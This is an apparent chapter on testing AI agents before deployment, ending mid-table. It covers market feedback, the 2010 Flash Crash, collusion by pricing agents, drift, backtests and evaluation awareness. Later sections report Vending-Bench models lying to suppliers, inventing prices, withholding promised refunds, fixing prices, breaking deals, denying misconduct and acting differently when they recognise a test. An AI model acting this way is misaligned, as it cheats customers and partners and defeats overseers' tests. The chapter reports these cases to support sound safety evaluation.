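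A stable rule is the best fit to the data it produces. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) describes a stable solution as one at which the data no longer change after deployment.

Developers may try to reach a stable rule by retraining, which means repeatedly choosing the best rule for the data that the last one produced. Whether this works depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε is how far the data move for each unit of change in the rule. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, so that each dataset has one clear best rule, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Retraining converges to a unique stable rule if

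ε < γ ÷ β

If any of these conditions fails, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

For example, suppose an agent charges whatever it predicts a rival will charge, and the rival charges $1.00 plus half of the agent's last price. If the agent minimises its squared prediction error, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges when ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5, so a starting price of $1.60 goes to $1.80, $1.90 and $1.95, and approaches $2.00. If the rival instead charged $1.00 plus 1.1 times the agent's last price, ε would be 1.1, and a price of $2.00 would rise to $3.20, $4.52 and $5.97 without settling.

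If the company has only ever charged $1.60, it can't tell these rivals apart from its records. A rival who charges $1.80 could be charging $1.00 plus half the agent's price, or 4 cents plus 1.1 times the agent's price. To estimate ε, the company has to try at least two prices on the real rival.

A stable rule may also be a bad one. At $2.00 the agent's predictions come true, but another price might be more profitable or fairer to customers. Retraining can fail to find a good rule. *Performative Prediction* gives a toy example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although the best rule is ½. Khorsandi and colleagues show that retraining converges for a wider range of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. This helps developers, but a safety case also has to cover the period before the rule settles.

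### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion of market value (CNNMoney, 2010). Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their staff's account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

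According to the report, a mutual fund company started an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using several methods, some of which took account of price and time.

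High-frequency traders, who use computers to trade very quickly and hold few contracts at a time, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, but traded nearly 140,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for the most intense part, about 15 seconds in which these traders were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. They traded over 27,000 contracts, roughly 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

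The selling program measured only volume, so it treated this as a busier market and sold faster. The economist Donald Marron, in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), describes this as positive feedback. A simplified formula shows how it works. If other traders pass on each contract that the program sells m more times within the minute, then

sales next minute = 9% × (unrelated trading + (1 + m) × sales this minute)

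Suppose unrelated trading is 20,000 contracts a minute. If nobody passes the program's contracts on, it settles at just under 2,000 sales a minute. If traders pass each one on five times, it settles at about 3,900, and at nine times it settles at 18,000. At eleven times, each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one further contract, and its selling rate keeps growing until it runs out of contracts or something stops it. As with retraining, whether the process settles depends on how strongly the market responds.

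*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-Mini's price fell by 5.1% in the 13 minutes after the program started. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

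The selling program would probably have passed a replay test. Recorded volume doesn't grow when other traders receive the program's contracts, so the program would have sold at a steady rate. Adding a fixed rule for price impact wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the rule would have lowered the price, which the program ignored, without raising the volume.

A simulated market of interacting traders could have revealed the feedback if it included traders who passed contracts on. Slides by Kirilenko and colleagues, also titled *The Flash Crash*, report that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the three previous days, so a tester could have modelled them from records of ordinary trading days. The tester would still have had to think of testing a very large sell order in a market with few buyers.

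The causes remain in dispute. Press reports named the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported the firm's reply that its 75,000 contracts were just 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that it was one of about 250 firms trading during the sell-off. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' account had not convinced everyone in the industry. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the market through large orders he intended to cancel, and the CFTC said he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

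The crash is therefore weak evidence that one program can bring down a market by itself, but better evidence that the average price response to an order can poorly predict the response on a bad day. Waddell & Reed's contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume. With a Y of 1 and daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law predicts a fall of 0.23%. The actual fall was more than 20 times as large, although other sellers and already nervous traders must account for some of the difference.

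### Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high

A shop's rivals may use pricing agents too. Researchers worry that such agents will learn to keep prices above the competitive level, even if their owners have no agreement and nobody designed the agents to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which programs set prices using Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The programs learned to charge high prices and to punish a rival's price cut with several periods of low prices. Sceptics doubted that this would happen in practice, because Q-learning needs a long and costly training period and competitors could easily exploit the programs.

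Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 periods in nearly the same simulated market. Each agent set its firm's price, then saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

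The agents' potential profits can be calculated from the experiment's demand formula. With a unit cost of $1.00, firms that compete in each period separately would charge about $1.47 and make about $22 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92 and make about $34 from each. But if one firm charges $1.92, the other can cut its price to $1.66 and make about $41 in that period. In a replay of the rival's recorded prices, undercutting would look like the better strategy every time. In the experiment, the rival could respond, and prices stayed above the competitive level.

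The prices the agents set depended on the wording of their instructions. Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations with each of two versions. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A company could easily choose between such phrases without realising that they matter.

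Fish and colleagues also investigated why prices stayed high. When they reset simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war, and no one could run the same experiment on a human manager. The main results also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

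Evidence from real markets suggests that the concern is realistic. Fish and colleagues cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. They also cite Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software. This is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station understand its own customers. The markup result is weaker evidence of collusion, because better estimates of demand could also raise markups.

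None of these studies establishes how often language-model agents will collude. The simulation shows that collusion can happen and helps to explain why, but it used only two firms, a fixed demand formula and two prompts, which are not a sample of real markets. In a real market, a rival might be a person who undercuts as a rule, or a third shop might open nearby. The field studies cover real markets, but mostly not language-model agents. The vending company could cite the simulation as a reason to check for collusion, but not as evidence that it happens in, say, 5% of locations.

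The company's usual tests might even reward keeping prices high. If the score is profit, two agents that do this both score well, and only their customers lose. The company also risks legal liability. In a speech that Fish and colleagues quote, a US Justice Department official warned companies, "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### When one agent is too small to matter

Agents are often too small to affect the market noticeably. In the square-root example, one agent's order moved the price by 0.02%, a hundredth of a typical day's movement. One vending machine won't change the national price of cola. If a company runs a single agent in a large market and nobody copies it, a replay of recorded prices with a small allowance for the agent's impact may be adequate.

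But whether an agent is small depends on its market. An order for $10,000 of shares is 0.01% of daily volume in a stock that trades $100 million a day, but 10% in one that trades $100,000. With the same volatility and Y, it moves the price of the second stock by 0.63%, as much as the 1,000 copies moved the first. A market can also become thin within minutes, as the E-Mini market did. And a shop that is tiny compared with the national economy may be the only competitor of the kiosk next door, whose owner will notice a price cut.

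Many small agents can also move a price as much as one large agent if they act alike. If 1,000 copies each bought or sold at random, most of their orders would cancel out. The remaining imbalance, typically about 0.3% of daily volume, would move the price by about 0.11%, compared with 0.63% if they all traded in the same direction. But copies that run on the same model, with similar instructions and the same news, are unlikely to choose at random. Other companies may rent the same model, so a company can't work out the combined effect from its own agents alone.

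A tester can investigate this by running many copies of the agent in the same simulated market instead of one copy in each of many separate markets. The result will still depend on how that market responds, so the test is worth repeating with several values of Y or of customers' price elasticity. If the agent loses too much money at any plausible value, the company has found a problem before deployment. If it passes at all of them, the company doesn't need to know the exact value, but it still has to defend the range it tested and the form of the rule.

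## Conditions that change after the test

Suppose the vending company has tested its agent over a sensible range of costs and customer responses, and the real market lies within this range on the day the agent starts work. Premise 4 requires the market to stay there. A few months later, the city might tax sugary drinks, or the office building around the machine might lose half its tenants. The company would then be relying on a test of conditions that no longer hold.

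Drift is change over time in the conditions an agent works under. Much of it comes from outside causes, such as seasons, new laws, new products and shocks like a pandemic, which would affect the shop whoever ran it. The agent's own success can also cause drift. If its machine makes good money, another company may install one in the same corridor. Unlike a price that jumps after a large order, this response might take a year and come from people who had never dealt with the agent.

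A tester can use history to estimate how likely changes are that the agent doesn't cause, for example by checking how often wholesale prices have risen by half within a year. As Lucas's critique implies, old records are less useful for predicting changes that the agent itself provokes.

Simulated economies include some changing conditions, such as the seasons and failing wholesalers in *Vending-Bench 2*. But that benchmark keeps each product's base sales and price elasticity fixed for the whole run, so it can't test how an agent copes when customers' tastes change.

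### Why long-running agents are more exposed

An agent that handles a single refund request finishes before much can change, whereas one that runs a shop for years will almost certainly meet conditions nobody tested. In an invented example, each month brings a 5% chance of a change that takes the shop outside the tested range. The probability that this has happened within n months is

1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>

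This comes to 14% after three months, 46% after a year and 84% after three years.

Errors also accumulate. For example, if a shop agent writes down that a wholesaler delivers in two days, and the wholesaler later starts taking a week, the agent may order too late for months. The overstocked agent in AutoVend would have been left with excess stock from its past orders even if it had made no further mistakes. Contracts can last longest. The three-year lease on Luna's shop in San Francisco commits Andon Labs to $270,000 in rent, regardless of the shop's sales.

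Drift makes such errors more expensive. An agent that misjudges next month's demand loses little if it can change the order tomorrow, but a lot if it has signed a contract for a year's supply.

Most tests start from scratch, without leftover stock or unpaid bills. Errors can build up over a simulated year, unlike in a test of single conversations, but a real agent in its third year starts each month with old notes, stock and contracts. A tester could copy these into the simulator and start new runs from there to find out how the agent behaves in its current state.

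### Trading strategies after their backtests

Finance has the best records for comparing tests with later results, because researchers can look up what a strategy would have earned after its backtest ended. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, made this comparison for 97 predictors from 80 published studies. A predictor is a fact about a company that researchers have linked to its later share returns, such as its size or how its share price compares with the value in its accounts. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. Over the years the original studies covered, these portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month.

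Returns could fall afterwards for at least two reasons. The original researchers may have picked out predictors that had done well partly by chance, or other investors may have learned about a predictor and competed the profit away. To separate these, McLean and Pontiff used the gap between the end of each study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months. During the gap, few investors knew about the predictor, so a fall in returns should mostly reflect chance. Returns were 26% lower than in the original years. After publication they were 58% lower, which leaves

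58% − 26% = 32%

as the estimated effect of other investors. Some traders probably found the predictors before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that chance could explain and 32% as the least that publication could explain.

Other evidence in the study supports this account. Trading in the affected shares increased after publication, and returns fell less where risk or trading costs would discourage competitors. Returns also fell by 53% after publication when McLean and Pontiff controlled for changes that affected all predictors in the same month.

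A later study, *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022), casts doubt on how much of the decline publication causes. A computer searched 29,000 accounting ratios and selected those that had predicted returns in the same years as the published studies. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the selected ratios kept 51%. If publication had caused much of the decline, the selected ratios should have kept more of their returns than the published predictors, since most of them never appeared in a journal. However, many captured the same ideas as the published predictors, so investors who traded on the published versions may have reduced the returns of both. The two studies disagree about the cause, but in both, a strategy lost about half its tested return.

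The timing of the decline is also hard to predict. Returns from the ratios that worked best between 1963 and 1980 did not fall on average from 1981 to 2004, but from 2005 to 2022 they were only about 40% of what they had been in the original period. An investor who checked after 20 years would have seen no sign of the decline.

### Picking the best of many attempts

A strategy can also disappoint because it never worked. Backtest overfitting happens when someone tries many strategies on the same past data and keeps the best one, which may have won by luck. Suppose a trader tries 1,000 independent strategies with no skill, each with an even chance of beating the market in any month. The probability that at least one of them beats it ten months in a row is

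1 − (1023/1024)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 62%

The trader would then have a strategy with a perfect ten-month record and an even chance of beating the market in the eleventh month.

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a fairly small number of attempts is enough to produce an impressive backtest, and observes that analysts rarely report how many they made. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) states that a computer can easily explore millions or even billions of variations.

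Trading strategies that did well in backtests have often performed poorly afterward. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading algorithms with the algorithms' later performance. The backtested Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above a safe interest rate divided by the volatility of its returns, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtested and later performance was larger for algorithms whose developers had run more backtests. The investment firm Alpha Architect (2018) cites a study of 215 strategies, developed and promoted by investment banks, whose performance fell by a median of 73% once they went live.

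It is hard to tell how much of such declines comes from overfitting and how much from real market changes. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that a strategy's year of publication alone explains 30% of the variance in how far its Sharpe ratio falls, with larger falls for newer strategies. This fits either explanation, because recent researchers have tried more ideas and also face more competitors.

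The vending company would overfit in the same way if it tried fifty sets of instructions for its agent in the same simulated years and reported only the cleanest record. Unlike a trader, who has only one 2008 to test on, the company can generate new simulated years and test the chosen instructions on those. But new years from the same simulator only correct for luck, and they would not show that the real market had since changed.

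### Traders that have read about the past

Language models can also have an unfair advantage in a backtest, even when no one intends it. A model learns from text written up to its training cutoff, which includes reports of which shares rose and fell. If a tester replays 2022 to a model trained in 2025, the model may recall how shares performed that year.

Wang (2026) measured this memory directly in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model's ranking of the shares had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was only 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

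The effect on returns looks large in *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested five published trading agents, all based on GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023. One test covered six months of 2021 and the other the last six months of 2024. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, but in the later one the agents' total returns were between 50% and 72% lower, and their Sharpe ratios between 51% and 62% lower.

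This comparison can't isolate the effect of memory, because two half-years with similar overall returns can still suit different strategies. Li and colleagues also promote their own remedy, so they benefit if the problem looks serious. Their other tests give some evidence that memory plays a part. GPT-4o and two rival models scored over 85% on 2,000 questions about past prices and market events. When the researchers altered the news, prices or company data given to the agents, between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Some of the altered facts may not have mattered, though, so an unchanged prediction isn't always a mistake.

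Memorised events can distort safety claims as well as profit figures. Suppose an agent replays early 2020 and sells its shares just before the pandemic crash. A tester might conclude that the agent recognises danger early, but it may have sold only because its training data covered the crash, and that data won't cover the next one.

A badly built replay can reveal future information even to a model with no memory of the period. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. appears alongside the 4:00 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it could act only after publication, at the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.067%.

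### Longer backtests and live prices

Longer tests make it harder to select a lucky period. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, a backtest that covers two decades and more than 100 companies, including some that were later delisted. Tests of many earlier agents covered less than a year and fewer than ten shares. One of these agents, FinMem, had a reported return of 61.8% on Tesla shares over six months. When the FINSABER team reran the same six months, FinMem returned 19.9% with one OpenAI model and 5.3% with another. Both results still beat holding Tesla shares, which lost 20.5%.

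The advantage disappeared in the longer test. Over 91 randomly chosen companies, simply holding the shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for an agent called FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The researchers also compared years in which the S&P 500 index rose by at least 20% with years in which it fell by at least 20%:

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio in strongly rising years | Sharpe ratio in sharply falling years |
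|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The agents took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell. The index seldom falls that far in a calendar year, so the last column depends on very little data. FINSABER also doesn't remove the models' memory of the past. Its designers point out that any such memory should have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing.

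Testing on live prices prevents models from relying on memory, because the outcomes were not in their training data. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 language models manage portfolios of US shares and prediction-market contracts for 50 days, using real prices and news but simulated trades. Models that ranked highly in a popular general comparison of chatbots did not necessarily trade well. Because the trades never reached the market, Yu and colleagues had to assume that they would not have moved prices. That assumption is reasonable for a small holding of Nvidia shares but less so for a thinly traded contract.

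A fifty-day live test may not include a market crash, and a tester can't repeat the same fifty days with next year's model. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that language models often make very different trades when given the same situation twice, so one live run is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves.

*AlphaCrafter* (2026) compares backtests with later simulated trading, run through a real broker's system after the models' training cutoffs. Several machine-learning methods did well in the backtests but much worse in the later trading, while AlphaCrafter, the agent system the paper introduces, stayed fairly stable. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the system's own developers.

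Agents with real money have not shown much skill either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which agents traded users' cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a second group of agents that used mostly pretend money. Neither group showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall, and the second group lost money. The laboratory that built both systems wrote the paper, so it had little reason to understate their success.

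Wang's own benchmark tries to be as repeatable as a backtest while protecting against leaks. It replays the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. Agents see each headline only after its publication time. They play each period twice, once with company names, dates and price levels disguised. Across 91 runs of six models, no agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. In the median run, that exposure accounted for 78% of the return. An agent could therefore look skilful, or safe, simply because it held shares while they were rising.

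An instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or dangerous markets had a more consistent effect. In six pairs of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, it reduced the share of money in stocks every time, by 30.3 percentage points on average. It also reduced the largest fall in the portfolio's value by 9.4 points. A company could reasonably trust this kind of result more than a profit figure, because holding cash limits losses without requiring the agent to predict prices. But Wang's software gave the agent a label for the state of the market, and that label might be wrong in a new kind of crisis.

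The study is a single-author preprint. It covers only small and mid-size models, so larger models might do better. It is also limited to weekly decisions about 56 large US companies.

### Randomising the simulated conditions

A tester who expects drift can build it into the simulation. Each run could start with randomly chosen demand, wholesale costs and delivery delays, then change them partway through. If the agent avoids serious losses across thousands of such runs, the company no longer depends on one forecast. Randomisation can also show where the agent starts to fail. If losses become common once wholesale costs rise by more than 60%, for example, the company knows to monitor those costs.

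Varying the conditions in a simulation covers only the kinds of change that somebody thought to vary. In early 2020, a designer might have varied an office vending machine's sales up or down by 50% and thought that range was wide. Within weeks, many offices were empty. An agent that handled every simulated slump well, because some customers always remained, might then have kept restocking a machine that nobody could reach.

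A simulation can also underestimate how often shocks occur together. Suppose a tester gives each year a 5% chance of a collapse in demand and, independently, a 5% chance that the main wholesaler fails. Both occur in only 0.25% of simulated years. In a real recession, one may cause the other, so the true figure could be close to 5%. An agent that survives either event alone might run out of cash when both happen. Reporting the harm rate separately for each combination is therefore safer than averaging over probabilities that the tester made up.

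A company can partly address this by having a second team invent changes that the agent's developers haven't seen. If the agent handles those as well as the familiar ones, that is some evidence that it can deal with surprises in general. The second team will also overlook some possibilities, but probably not all the same ones as the developers.

### An expiry date for the evidence

Because no test can cover every later change, a safety case based on simulated years should include an expiry date for that evidence and a list of events that would void it sooner. The company can write much of this list from the simulator's settings. If wholesale costs never rose by more than half in the runs, a larger rise voids the evidence. A rival machine in the building also voids it if the simulated shop had no rivals, as does a new payment system if every run used the old one.

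Test evidence still needs an expiry date to cover changes that nobody lists or notices. In the invented example with a 5% monthly chance of leaving the tested range, the company might accept at most a 20% chance that its evidence is out of date. It would have to retest after four months, when the chance reaches about 19%. The company could base the 5% estimate partly on how often conditions changed in the past, but it would have to add a margin for rivals and others who react to the agent's success.

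When the evidence expires, the company should reduce the agent's permissions until it has retested the agent. For example, a person could approve large orders again, or the bank could enforce a lower spending limit. Retesting need not take long or cost much. At Andon Labs' prices, fifty simulated years with GPT-6 Sol cost about $5,200. But the company must first update the simulator with recent sales, prices and complaints, or it will only test the agent in the old market again.

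## When the agent recognises that the market is not real

Even an up-to-date simulator is useful only if the agent behaves in it as it would in the shop, which is premise 5 of the company's argument. Volkswagen's cars needed special software to detect a test, but a language model may recognise one without any, from the same clues a person would notice.

### Clues that a market is artificial

*Vending-Bench* contains many such clues. The agent starts with a round sum, and its clock jumps whenever it uses a tool. The wholesalers all reply first thing the next morning, and they probably sound alike because one language model writes for them all. An invented wholesaler has no history beyond its own emails. Some actions have no consequences. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI never got an answer because nobody had programmed one, as Lukas Petersson explains in Latent Space's *Reality*,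 a podcast interview with Andon Labs' two founders.

Real shops also start with round sums and get automated replies, so one clue proves little. But a simulated year gives the agent thousands of messages to judge by. In an invented example, the agent starts with even odds that the market is real and then notices 200 independent details, each only 5% likelier in a simulation. The odds that it is in a simulation become

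1.05<sup>200</sup> ≈ 17,000 to 1

Real clues overlap, so they would add up more slowly, but a long simulation is clearly harder to disguise than a short one.

Models also have practice at recognising simulations. Axel Backlund, the other founder, told Latent Space that they are extremely good at it, and that developers probably train them in many simulations, often while telling them that the setting is real. The AI ethicist Henry Shevlin similarly says in Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that current models have a good grasp of training and testing.

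### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The easiest way to measure it is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests or simulations. Developers report safety results in system cards published with new models, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a 2026 talk, Petersson showed a chart from Anthropic that scores recent Claude models from 1 to 10 on how openly they express this awareness, and also on misaligned behaviour. The awareness axis ends at 2.2, so the average scores were low. Petersson interprets Anthropic's results to mean that models behave differently the more they recognise a simulation.

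A low awareness score is only mildly reassuring. An average near 1 can include a few runs in which the model was certain it was being tested, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Comparing different models also can't show that awareness caused their behaviour, because the models differ in other ways.

A tester can also ask the agent whether it thinks it is in a simulation. Petersson finds that models which suspect a simulation readily say so, while the others treat the question as a philosophical one. But asking may itself make the agent suspicious. The tester also needs to know how often the agent raises the same suspicion in real use, since an agent that calls everything a simulation would be right about every simulated run.

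Another method is to tell the agent that the market is simulated and see what changes. This measures the effect of the belief, not how often the agent forms it by itself. Backlund told Latent Space that an agent in *Vending-Bench* misbehaved more when Andon Labs told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody, but he gave no figures. The statement that its actions affected nobody may have had a separate effect.

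### Better behaviour or worse

An agent that thinks someone is judging it may behave better than it would in a real shop. If it thinks it is playing a game, it may behave worse. Let a be the share of runs in which the agent recognises the simulation. Then

simulated harm rate = a × rate when it recognises the simulation + (1 − a) × rate when it doesn't

If the agent recognises 90% of runs as simulated and never does harm in those, only about 300 of 3,000 runs without harm show how it behaves when it believes the market is real. The upper bound on its harm rate in that case is then about 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every run, the test gives no upper bound on that rate.

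Suppose instead that the agent cheats in 30% of the runs it recognises as simulated and in 1% of the others. If it recognises 90% of the runs, the simulated rate is 27.1%, far above the 1% expected in a shop that it takes to be real. The company can't correct for either error without knowing how often the agent recognises the simulation and whether it then cheats more or less.

The belief that a market is simulated can lead the same model to collude in one case and refuse in another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Opus 4.8 reasoning that the simulation allowed rivals to coordinate prices by message. The model noted that a tool existed for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that this kind of coordination wasn't against the rules, and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. Another time, it declined to collude because it judged this risky and probably against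 the rules. Andon Labs concluded that the model's refusals seemed to come more from fear of bad consequences than from ethics. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had explained its refusals by saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

If an agent refuses to collude because it recognises that the market is not real, its refusal is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real shop. It might collude there if it judged that nobody would find out.

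### Cartels, invented quotes and unpaid refunds

Andon Labs did not design *Vending-Bench* to provoke misconduct, and began to study misconduct closely only after testing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's average of $8,017.59 was then a record. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' report, describes how the model told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had also ordered from competitors. The supplier cut the price by 40%. The model also quoted rivals' prices for crisps, but those prices appear nowhere in the simulation's data.

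When a customer named Bonnie complained about an expired chocolate bar, the agent promised her $3.50 and never sent it. In the reasoning that Petersson showed, it first decided not to pay, then decided to pay because answering more emails would cost more than the refund, and finally decided not to. Its year-end review listed avoiding refunds as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When a rival based on GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. Unlike the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied, these agents made explicit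 agreements.

Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and Andon Labs found no instance of it deceiving anyone. Claude Fable 5 lied to suppliers, as earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model started every cartel in five Arena runs. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models formed cartels at the same rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

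Claude Opus 5 broke the most agreements in an Arena test in July but did not earn the most. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also ignored complaints, whereas Opus 4.6 had falsely promised refunds. Some press reports link Opus 5's conduct to a winning balance of $11,182, but TechFeed reports that this figure comes from runs without competitors, and that in the Arena Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

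### What the misconduct implies for a real shop

These results show that the models can devise such strategies and that some will use them when told to make money, but not how often the same agents would cheat real people. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* raises the same caveat.

Several transcripts show that the agents recognised that the setting was simulated. Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time", and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A defender of these models could say that they behaved like people playing a video game. Petersson told Latent Space that nobody worries much when a person kills a character in *Grand Theft Auto*, because people can tell the game from real life.

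Recognising the simulation doesn't explain all the misconduct, however. When Opus 4.6 reasoned about Bonnie's refund, it never mentioned a simulation. It weighed dishonesty, bad reviews and the time that further emails would take, all of which would matter in a real shop. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", yet later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs thinks such models look for excuses for what they already want to do. If so, the simulation may only have been a convenient excuse, and the models could find others in a real shop.

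Other models behaved better in the same artificial market. Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refund requests it received for faulty items, while GPT-5.5 paid all of them, so the setting alone doesn't force an agent to cheat. Petersson cautions that a well-behaved model might just be better at hiding its intentions. The difference between developers also hasn't lasted, since GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon charged less than that itself.

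The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions. *Vending-Bench* tells agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance, which some would read as permission to cheat. In the Arena runs with Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card. Petersson told Latent Space that agents stop misbehaving if the instructions say that only their ethics count, and that milder wordings give results in between. The vending company should therefore test the agent with the instructions it will use. But it can't rely on harmless wording to keep the agent honest, because a manager might later add a demanding sales target.

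The video-game defence also requires the agent to know when it is no longer in a game. Petersson said he wouldn't bet on that. If an agent had 20,000 real conversations a year and mistook 1% of them for simulated ones, it would treat real customers as simulated 200 times a year. These errors could become more common as simulations improve, because a model that has seen many convincing simulations has less reason to believe that a real shop is real.

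A simulation can also have real effects. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had acted on real systems during tests, in some cases because of a misconfiguration. Clark's headline for *Import AI 466* (2026) refers to "OpenAI's accidental AI hacker". The effects were real whatever the agents believed about those systems, so the company should check that its simulated shop can't send a real email or make a real payment.

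### More realistic settings

A tester could try to remove the clues by having several models write the suppliers' emails, varying the delay before each reply, avoiding round sums and giving invented firms a longer history. These changes are worth making anyway, because they also make the test more like running the real shop.

Testers cannot easily tell when a simulated market is convincing enough. An agent that stops mentioning simulations may no longer suspect that it is in one, or it may have stopped writing its suspicions down. Testers can only remove the clues they notice, and a model trained on far more emails than any tester has read may detect others. Petersson thinks it is practically impossible to imitate real customers completely.

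### Replaying real operating histories

Andon Labs has tried starting the simulation from a real business. It copies the agent's environment, including its past messages and records, and lets the copy continue with simulated events. The history before the copy is real, so it contains no artificial clues. Petersson reports that this greatly reduces signs that the agent is aware of the simulation, and that in the first few turns the agent cannot tell that anything has changed. On stage, he asked a copied shop agent whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a very real store.

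This method also allows testers to repeat an incident that happened only once. On one of Andon Labs' AI-run radio stations, a presenter based on Google's Gemini had agreed to play a marching song associated with the Nazi era. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models:

| Model | Share of trials in which it played the song |
|---|---|
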